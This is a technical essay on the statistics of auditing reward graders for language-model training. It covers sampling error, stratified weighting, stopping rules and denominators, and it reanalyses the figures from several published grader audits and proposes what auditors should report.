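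Some apparent grader errors come from mismatched definitions. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes a human review of 25 cases in which a language-model judge seemed to have flagged an error in a sound answer. In 22, the answer did contain an error, but not the one the automatic label tracked. In two, the label was wrong, and one case was unclear. In Zhang's audit, the share of definitely wrong programs fell from 68.8% to 59.9% and then 47.6% as Zhang revised the rules for what counted as wrong. That 21-point drop is nearly as wide as the full interval from resampling tasks.

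### A stratum with no errors in the sample may still hold many

The 3% limit for 100 confirmed negatives comes from the "rule of three". If a random sample of n outputs contains no cases of something, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. At that rate, a sample of n would contain none 5% of the time.

If an audit of A finds no correct outputs among 384 rejected ones, the estimated false omission rate and its standard error are both zero, and estimated recall is 100%. But the sample is compatible with about 750 correct ones among the 97,000 rejected outputs, which would put recall at 78%. Bootstrapping doesn't help, because resampling 384 incorrect outputs never produces a correct one.

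If all 97,000 rejected outputs were in one stratum, only about one audit in 50 would find no correct outputs in its sample. But finding none is normal when an audit labels 285 of the 93,000 outputs that both graders reject. The upper limit for that stratum is then about 970 correct outputs, although the true number is 170. An audit that estimates recall at 77% from such a sample can't rule out a recall of 60%.

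The same arithmetic applies to other checks that find nothing. Xin's two annotators agreed on all 200 outputs that both labelled, a rate Xin calls higher than expected for sometimes ambiguous judgements. Even at face value, that result is compatible with disagreement on 1.5% of outputs. *Eval-Pair Matrix* does report an upper bound, of about 12%, after its reviewers found no genuine false alarm in 25 cases. Counting the unclear case as a false alarm would raise the bound to about 18%.

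An audit can find no errors in a small sample even when the grader makes them, as happened with Zhang's check for leaky tests. Programs that the models wrote during training exposed wrong acceptances on 74 exercises that the check had scored as clean. Those scores were based on a median of 14 passing programs, and finding no wrong ones among 14 is compatible with almost 20% of passing programs being wrong.

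For recall, Webber recommends a Bayesian interval that keeps some width even when a sample count is zero. The method adds 0.5 to the counts of correct and incorrect outputs sampled from each pile. It then draws thousands of plausible totals of correct outputs for the accepted and rejected piles, calculates recall for each pair, and takes the middle 95% of the results. In Webber's tests, these intervals contained the true recall about as often as intended, while intervals based on the normal approximation often fell short of that rate.

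When the sample contains no correct outputs, the choice of prior matters. For zero out of 384, Webber's prior gives an upper limit of about 630 correct outputs in A, while a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives about 925. The added halves also accumulate across strata. If the auditor split the same 384 labels among ten equal strata and still found no correct outputs, the average plausible total would rise from about 130 to about 1,200. If the auditor labelled sparse strata at the same rate, it is safer to merge them for this calculation.

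Choi and colleagues give an interval that needs no assumption about error rates. Its width depends only on the number of labels in each stratum and the stratum's share W of the population:

95% margin = √(1.84 × sum of W²/n)

With 116 accepted and 384 rejected outputs, the margin is 6.7 points, and it can't shrink to zero. Only 3.7% of A's outputs are correct, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful for judging recall.

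### The outputs counted may not be the ones that matter

The recall formula combines error rates from the labels with the counts N1 and N0 from the grader's log. If the labels and counts come from different sets of outputs, the recall estimate can be wrong even when every input is accurate. For example, the pass rate in A might rise from 3% to 6% after the audit while precision and the false omission rate stay the same. Recall would then be 85%, but an auditor who used the old counts would report 74%.

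Filtering has a similar effect. Some training pipelines discard groups in which all outputs get the same verdict, as about 65% of groups did in Xin's data. Suppose that A's 3,000 accepted outputs come from 1,500 groups of eight, and that these groups also contain 500 of the 970 wrong rejections. Within these groups, the false omission rate is 5.6% and recall is 84%. Those figures describe the outputs that changed the model. The overall recall of 74% also counts correct outputs that had no effect because the grader rejected their whole group. An auditor could reasonably use either recall figure, but the labels and counts must come from the same set of outputs.

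Removing duplicates before sampling also changes what the audit measures, from the share of rewards that went to wrong outputs to the share of distinct outputs that are wrong. In Zhang's audit, removing duplicate programs only changed the share from 47.6% to 48.8%. Giving each task equal weight, however, raised the share to 80.8%, so tasks with many of these programs must have had a smaller share of definitely wrong ones than tasks with few.

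Updating the grader changes its verdicts but not the gold labels, so the auditor can run the new version on the outputs people have already labelled and recount the errors, as long as the weights still reflect the old verdicts that determined the sample. Even a small update can matter. Xin's strictest and most lenient rule-based graders accepted 24.7% and 26.3% of the same outputs, and that difference of 1.6% of all outputs is larger than the 0.97% that A's grader wrongly rejects.

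To avoid these mismatches, the auditor can save a list of all eligible outputs before sampling, with each one's prompt, verdict, grader version and training step. The sample and the counts should both come from that list.

### Stopping or reallocating after a look at the labels

An auditor who labels in batches and stops when the result looks good will tend to stop on an overestimate. *Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification* (Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem for classifiers whose quality lawyers may have to prove in court. Developers often add training data, test again, and stop once the estimate reaches the target. Because the estimate fluctuates around the true value, it is more likely to reach the target when it is too high.

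Stopping an audit as soon as the results look good can greatly increase the chance of overstating a grader's precision. For example, if a grader's true precision is 90%, and the auditor labels accepted outputs in batches of 20, up to a total of 200, and stops once measured precision is at least 95%, about 45% of audits will report a precision of 95% or more. If the auditor labels all 200 before calculating precision, fewer than 1% will.

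Ordinary confidence intervals are also designed to be calculated only once. If an auditor calculates a 95% interval at ten equally spaced points during labelling, at least one of the ten will exclude the true value about 19% of the time.

Bagdouri and colleagues suggest using any methods during development, then fixing the classifier and the size of the test sample, and using that sample once. Rough or even biased estimates from development can help choose the size, because they can't affect the validity of the final test.

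When waiting for the full sample is impractical, the auditor can set the number of stages in advance and use a higher confidence level at each. With five stages, using 99% intervals keeps the chance that at least one interval misses the true value at or below 5%, but makes each interval about 31% wider than a 95% interval.

An auditor who doesn't want to fix the number of stages can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% chance of all containing the true value, however long the audit continues. One simple version sets the error rate at check k to 5%/(k(k + 1)), which is 2.5% at the first check and 0.8% at the second, so the rates never add up to more than 5%. At the fifth check, the interval is about 60% wider than an ordinary 95% interval, so planning fixed stages is worthwhile if the auditor can stick to them.

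Changing the allocation of labels after seeing results can bias the estimate itself. Suppose an auditor of A labels 20 rejected outputs and adds 400 more only if the first 20 include a correct one. In 82% of audits, the first 20 include no correct outputs, so the estimated false omission rate stays at zero. In the rest, the extra labels lower a high first estimate. Averaged over all audits, the pooled estimate is 0.22%, less than a quarter of the true rate.

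The bias becomes negligible if every stratum gets a large second sample whatever the first one shows, as happens in A with the smoothed pilot rates described earlier. To remove it completely, the auditor can estimate each stratum's rate once from each stage and average the two estimates with weights chosen before the audit. Both estimates are unbiased whatever the first stage shows, provided that the auditor labels at least one randomly chosen output from every stratum in each stage.

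## What have published audits of reward graders sampled, and what do their figures mean?

Five recent audits of reward graders each report a percentage, and nearly every percentage has a different denominator. Xu and colleagues had language models recheck answers that a mathematics grader had rejected. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) rechecked a sample of rejections during training. Zhang examined programs that passed the training tests but failed a stricter set. Xin labelled mathematics answers chosen by their form and by whether graders disagreed about them. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a grader on equal numbers of valid and invalid outputs.

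| Audit | Outputs checked | Main figure | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 226,000 rejected answers | 38.5% correct | False omission rate |
| Cai and colleagues | About a tenth of rejections | Varies during training | False-negative rate, after a conversion |
| Zhang | All 2,821 accepted programs that failed extra tests | 47.57% wrong | Share of wrong programs in one part of the accepted outputs |
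| Xin | 5,556 answers from many strata | 75.9% and 89.5% accuracy | Unweighted accuracy in the sample |
| Li and colleagues | 100 valid and 100 invalid outputs | 2% errors each way | False-negative and false-positive rates on constructed cases |

### Checking only the rejected outputs

Xu and colleagues generated four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems, about a million in all. They kept the 226,000 that had a final answer in the required format and that the grader had rejected, then asked two language models whether each was correct. Both models judged about 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct.

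This is a false omission rate. Xu and colleagues describe it that way in their introduction, but in the abstract they write that "over 38% of model-generated responses" suffer from false negatives. The 87,000 false negatives are about 9% of all the responses.

Neither figure is the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that the grader rejects. Xu and colleagues don't report that rate for this dataset, but it can be roughly estimated from their counts. If the grader accepted the other 774,000 answers and they were all correct, it wrongly rejected 87,000 of 861,000 correct answers, or about 10%.

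That estimate assumes that every answer was in the required format, that the grader never accepted a wrong answer, and that the two language models found all the wrong rejections. None of these assumptions is likely to be exactly true, but moderate departures from them change the estimate little. If a tenth of the million answers had the wrong format, the rate would be 11.4%. If 2% of the accepted answers were wrong, it would be 10.3%. Gupta and Joshi also cite a similar figure from Cai and colleagues, who found that a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems.

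The 38.5% is useful for deciding whether to recheck rejected answers, because it means that nearly four in ten rechecks will recover a correct answer. The 10% measures how often correct answers go unrewarded.

The false omission rate also depends heavily on the model's accuracy, which was about 86% by the estimate above. If the same grader, still rejecting 10% of correct answers and all incorrect ones, judged a model that was right half the time, its false omission rate would be 9%. For a model that was right 97% of the time, it would be 77%.

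When Xu and colleagues later trained models with this grader, it wrongly rejected about 20% of outputs, more than twice the 9% in the original dataset. The models were different, but the choice of prompts probably contributed to the increase too. They trained on prompts for which the grader had accepted exactly one of the four original answers. This selection favours prompts whose correct answers the grader can't recognise, so the 20% applies to those prompts and not to the whole dataset.

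They checked only accepted answers by hand, drawing 200 at random from the 87,000 that both language models had judged correct, and found one mistake. This is good evidence that few of the 87,000 are wrong (at most about 2,400, using a 95% limit). The check did not include the 139,000 rejected answers, which at least one of the models had judged incorrect. If 5% of those were in fact correct, the overall share of correct answers would be 41.6% instead of 38.5%.

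Splitting the 200 labels between the answers judged correct and the rest would have covered both possibilities. If 0.5% of the first group and 5% of the second were misjudged, Neyman allocation would put 34 labels on the first and 166 on the second.

Cai and colleagues build a similar recheck into training. They propose reweighting the training update so that, on average, it points in the direction it would take with error-free rewards. This correction needs only the rule-based grader's false-negative rate, which they estimate by sending some of its rejections to a small language model. Gupta and Joshi report that about 10% of the rejections are sent.

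The recheck directly estimates the false omission rate. Converting that to a false-negative rate with the recall formula also requires the number of accepted outputs and their precision.

Skipping the conversion could be seriously misleading. In example A, 1% of rejected outputs are correct, but the false-negative rate is 26%. In example B, 20% of rejected outputs are correct, but the false-negative rate is 0.6%. An engineer who mistook the share of rejected outputs that are correct for the false-negative rate would apply a strong correction in B, where the grader rejects almost no correct outputs, and almost none in A, where it rejects about a quarter of them.

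Accepted outputs are never rechecked, so their precision has to be assumed. This assumption usually has little effect on the estimated false-negative rate. Assuming perfect precision in A gives 24% instead of 26%, and the rule-based grader that Cai and colleagues tested on MATH-500 accepted no incorrect outputs. But the recheck can't measure the false-positive rate, so in B it would not reveal that the grader accepts 45% of incorrect outputs.

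The small language model's mistakes probably matter more when correct outputs are scarce. If the model did no better than A's second grader, which accepts 4,000 rejected outputs when only 970 are correct, its uncorrected verdicts would give an estimated false-negative rate of about 57%.

The estimate is also noisy from one training step to the next. If a step in A used 1,024 outputs, about 993 would be rejected, 99 of those would be rechecked, and on average only one of the 99 would be correct. Averaging over 100 steps would reduce the sampling error to about a tenth of the estimate, but would hide any change during those steps.

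The correction also assumes that all correct outputs are equally likely to be rejected. It can still help when this isn't quite true. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 in an experiment where errors depended on the answer's format. With real graders, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. When the errors came from wrong reference answers that matched the model's own mistakes, the correction failed even with the true error rates.

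### Checking every suspicious acceptance

Of the 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, Zhang found 1,342 (47.57%) to be definitely wrong. Weighting each task equally raises the share to 80.8%.

Suppose, for example, that one task has 97 such programs, none of them wrong, and another has three, all wrong. Then 3% of the programs are wrong, but the average of the two tasks' error rates is 50%. That average weights each program by one divided by the number of programs from its task, so a program from the second task counts about 32 times as much as one from the first.

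Zhang's data contain tasks similar to the first one. One task required a function that takes whole numbers, but three of the extra tests used decimals, which crashed valid solutions. All 97 of its programs failed for reasons like this. On another task, 73 programs failed because the extra tests required something the instructions didn't mention. A third task contributed 78 programs, most of them correct but too slow for the extra tests. Only two of these 248 programs were definitely wrong. Without the three tasks, the overall share would rise from 47.57% to 52%.

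The program-weighted figure shows how much of the disputed reward went to wrong code. The task average is more useful to someone repairing tests, because it indicates whether a task with disputed programs is likely to have a real gap in its original tests. By that measure, most such tasks have a gap, and 94.3% of the audited tasks had at least one definitely wrong program.

The precision of the original tests also depends on the programs that passed both sets, so neither figure measures it. Zhang reports enough to estimate it. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones made up 8.82% of all outputs, and programs that passed both made up 49.97%. (In one passage Zhang describes the 8.82% as a share of rewarded outputs, but the other figures put that share at 15%.) The training runs therefore produced about 32,000 programs and rewarded about 18,800 of them.

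If every program that passed both sets was correct, 1,342 of the 18,800 rewarded programs were wrong, and the original tests had a precision of 92.9%. Treating every failure on the extra tests as a wrong program would give a precision of 85%. The audit therefore raised the estimate by about eight percentage points, even though it covered less than a sixth of the rewarded programs.

The other 16,000 rewarded programs form a second stratum that nobody has labelled. Labelling a random 200 of them, each with a weight of 80, would complete the precision estimate. If all 200 were correct, the 95% upper limit for that stratum would be about 240 wrong programs, and precision would be between 91.6% and 92.9%.

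Estimating recall would require sampling a third stratum, the roughly 13,200 programs that failed the original tests, because some of them may be correct. When Zhang trained models on the extra tests instead, 494 of the 39,584 rewarded programs failed the original ones. These 494 programs would be a natural place to look for wrong rejections, but they come from separate training runs, so they can't be added to the counts above.

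### Pooling labels from many strata

Xin's 5,556 labelled answers came from a set of 199,984. Xin divided the answers by their form, such as fractions or intervals, and by whether four rule-based graders all accepted the answer, all rejected it or disagreed. A grader that requires an exact match agreed with the human labels on 75.9% of answers. A looser grader that first standardizes spacing and mathematical notation agreed on 89.5%.

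Both figures are unweighted averages. Multiplying each form's accuracy by its number of labels, adding the results and dividing by 5,556 reproduces them. But the mix of forms among the labelled answers is very different from the mix in the full set, as the next table shows. The table's last column uses the main answer form of each group of eight answers, which should be close to the mix among individual answers.

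| Answer form | Exact-match accuracy | Looser accuracy | Share of labels | Share of all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small numbers | 76.3% | 77.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Other symbolic answers | 69.6% | 94.0% | 16.2% | 30.2% |
| Fractions | 72.0% | 95.3% | 16.2% | 15.3% |
| Text units | 60.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| Trailing whitespace | 94.4% | 94.4% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Roots | 89.0% | 96.8% | 12.2% | 1.1% |
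| Large numbers | 86.9% | 91.2% | 11.7% | 1.0% |
| Intervals and tuples | 63.5% | 96.0% | 13.1% | 0.6% |

Roots, large numbers and intervals make up 37% of the labels but less than 3% of the groups. Reweighting the labels by answer form lowers the accuracies to about 73% and 85%.

Even the reweighted figures can't be right for all 199,984 answers. Any answer that matches the reference exactly still matches after tidying, so the looser grader accepts everything the exact-match grader accepts. The looser grader accepted 26.0% of all answers and the exact-match grader accepted 24.7%, so they disagree on only 1.3%. Their accuracies can therefore differ by at most 1.3 percentage points, but the gap is 13.6 points in the labelled sample and 11.6 after reweighting by form.

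The rest of the gap comes from the second sampling criterion. Xin deliberately oversampled answers on which the graders disagreed, which make up 24% of the labels (1,328 of 5,556) but probably only about 2% of the full set. Correcting for this requires the number of answers and the number of labels in each combination of answer form and grader agreement. Xin's tables don't give those counts, but the released grader verdicts and answer forms should be enough to calculate them.

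Without the counts, the labels provide little information about overall accuracy. When all four graders agree, the exact-match grader and the looser one make the same mistakes. The totals are consistent with about 11 to 586 such mistakes among the 4,228 labelled answers on which the graders agreed. Even if those answers were typical of all answers on which the graders agree, the exact-match grader's accuracy on the full set could be anywhere from about 85% to 98%.

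The labels are much more informative about the disagreements. In the sample, the two graders disagreed on 1,328 answers, and the exact-match grader made about 753 more mistakes than the looser one. The looser grader must therefore have been right in at least 78% of the cases where only it accepted the answer. If the sampled disagreements are typical, switching to the looser grader would raise accuracy on all answers by 0.7 to 1.3 points.

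Other figures in the same comparison cover only part of the sample. A grader that compares numbers was right on 98.2% of the 1,717 labelled answers it could judge. Ranking this figure against the 75.9% would require comparing both graders on those same answers, and Xin warns against reading the accuracies as a ranking.

### Testing on equal numbers of valid and invalid outputs

In the tasks built by Li and colleagues, an AI agent sees examples of what a scientific program does and has to write its own version. The grader then runs this version on hidden inputs and compares its outputs with those of the original program. To test the grader, the researchers altered correct outputs, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes so that they became wrong. Two reviewers judged 200 of these cases without knowing the expected answer and, after resolving their disagreements, classed 100 as valid and 100 as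 invalid. The grader rejected two of the valid cases and accepted two of the invalid cases.

The 2% error rates are calculated separately for valid and invalid outputs, so unlike precision they don't depend on the mix of the two. Precision in the sample is 98% because half the cases are valid. If only 3% of a model's outputs were valid, then out of 10,000 outputs the grader would accept 294 of the 300 valid ones and 194 of the 9,700 invalid ones. Precision would be 294/488, or 60%.

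Agents often do this poorly on the real tasks. The next table estimates the share of each model's attempts that were actually correct, using the Rogan–Gladen correction described earlier and assuming that the grader accepts 2% of incorrect attempts and rejects 2% of correct ones.

| Model and tasks | Accepted | Estimated share correct | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, 3,000 tasks | 22.8% | 21.7% | 93% |
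| GPT-5.6 Sol, 100 tasks | 20% | 18.8% | 92% |
| Kimi-K3, 100 tasks | 6% | 4.2% | 68% |
| Grok 4.6, 100 tasks | 4% | 2.1% | 51% |
| Four other models, 100 tasks each | 3% | 1.0% | 34% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1, 100 tasks | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The last rows are almost certainly too pessimistic. The invalid test cases were often close to correct, whereas many real failures are obvious. For example, 130 of the 756 failed attempts in the eight-model comparison left no program to run. A real program must also match the original on an average of 2.8 hidden inputs, so one that gets past the grader on one input may fail on the next. The table mainly shows that even a 2% false-positive rate would be as large as some of the success rates being measured.

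The 2% is also uncertain, because two errors in 100 cases give a 95% Wilson interval of 0.6% to 7.0%. If 3% of outputs were valid, precision would be 84% at the low end of that interval and 30% at the high end.

A larger test by the same researchers found a much lower false-positive rate. Before the human review, they compared the grader's decisions with the intended labels of 1,200 altered outputs. The grader accepted 3 of 800 invalid outputs (0.4%) and rejected 6 of 400 valid ones (1.5%). If 3% of outputs were valid, its precision would be 89%. The human review may be more accurate, because the reviewers overturned 4 of the 200 intended labels. Both tests found so few errors that a few changed labels are enough to explain much of the difference.

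Weighting each kind of task by its share of the full collection would lower the false-negative rate from 1.5% to 0.5%. All six valid outputs that the grader rejected were among the 24 from geometry tasks, which made up 6% of the audit but only 2% of the full collection.

Li and colleagues had also tested the final grader on 28,808 invalid outputs during development and found no wrong acceptances. The rule of three would put the false-positive rate below about 0.01% if these outputs were a fresh random sample, but they had used these tests to adjust the grader. Once the grader's settings were final, they tested it on the new set of tasks and found a rate of 0.4%, about 36 times that limit. The new test also used some different kinds of alteration, so not all of the increase comes from reusing the development cases.

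Precision is probably the rate that matters most for this project, because Li and colleagues went on to train a model on 1,422 attempts that the grader had accepted. The most direct way to estimate it would be to label some of those attempts. The grader accepted 685 attempts in the first full round. If precision was 93%, labelling a random sample of 100 of those 685 would estimate it with a standard error of about 2.4 points. The estimate would not depend on how closely the constructed cases resemble real ones.

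### What to publish with an audit

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi propose a list of items that studies of training with automated graders should report. For the grader itself, they ask for:

- its name, version and settings, including how it extracts the final answer and which outputs it can judge;
- its false-positive and false-negative rates, or Youden's J with an interval, measured on the trained model's own outputs at the start and end of training;
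- whether its errors are random or follow a pattern, with wrong acceptances and wrong rejections tested separately;
- how often it returns no valid verdict, and how a grader that is itself a language model responds to deliberate attempts to fool it.

They also ask researchers to report a trusted measure of performance alongside the training reward, to check the reference answers, and to release their code and the grader's verdicts.

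These items would have prevented several of the problems above. Reporting both error rates would have made the denominator of the 38.5% clear, and measuring them on the model's own outputs would have required real attempts at the scientific tasks. But the list omits how many outputs the grader accepted and rejected, which a reader needs to calculate precision from the two error rates. It also omits the sampling rates, which a reader needs to check whether a pooled percentage was weighted correctly.

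The auditor therefore also needs to report N1, N0, the probability of selecting each output, and, for each stratum, how many outputs were labelled and how many of those were correct. If the auditor split the accepted or rejected outputs further, they need to report the same information for every stratum. For a typical audit of A that uses the second grader's flag, this fits in a small table.

| Stratum | Outputs | Labelled | Chance of selection | Labelled correct |
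|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 3,000 | 100 | 1 in 30 | 90 |
| Rejected, flagged | 4,000 | 115 | 1 in 35 | 23 |
| Rejected, not flagged | 93,000 | 285 | 1 in 326 | 1 |

A reader can calculate from this table that precision is 90%, recall is 71% and the false-positive rate is 0.3%. Pooling the labels without weights would have given a recall of 79%, so the reader can also tell whether the auditor weighted them. The recall estimate is fragile because the one correct output in the last row stands for 326 others, and without it the estimate would have been 77%.

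When selection probabilities vary within a stratum, as they do in importance sampling, the auditor should publish the probability for each labelled output. Publishing the number of different prompts in each stratum and a prompt identifier for each label also helps readers allow for correlated errors. For example, readers of Zhang's data need the task identifiers to calculate either the task average or the wider interval that comes from resampling tasks.
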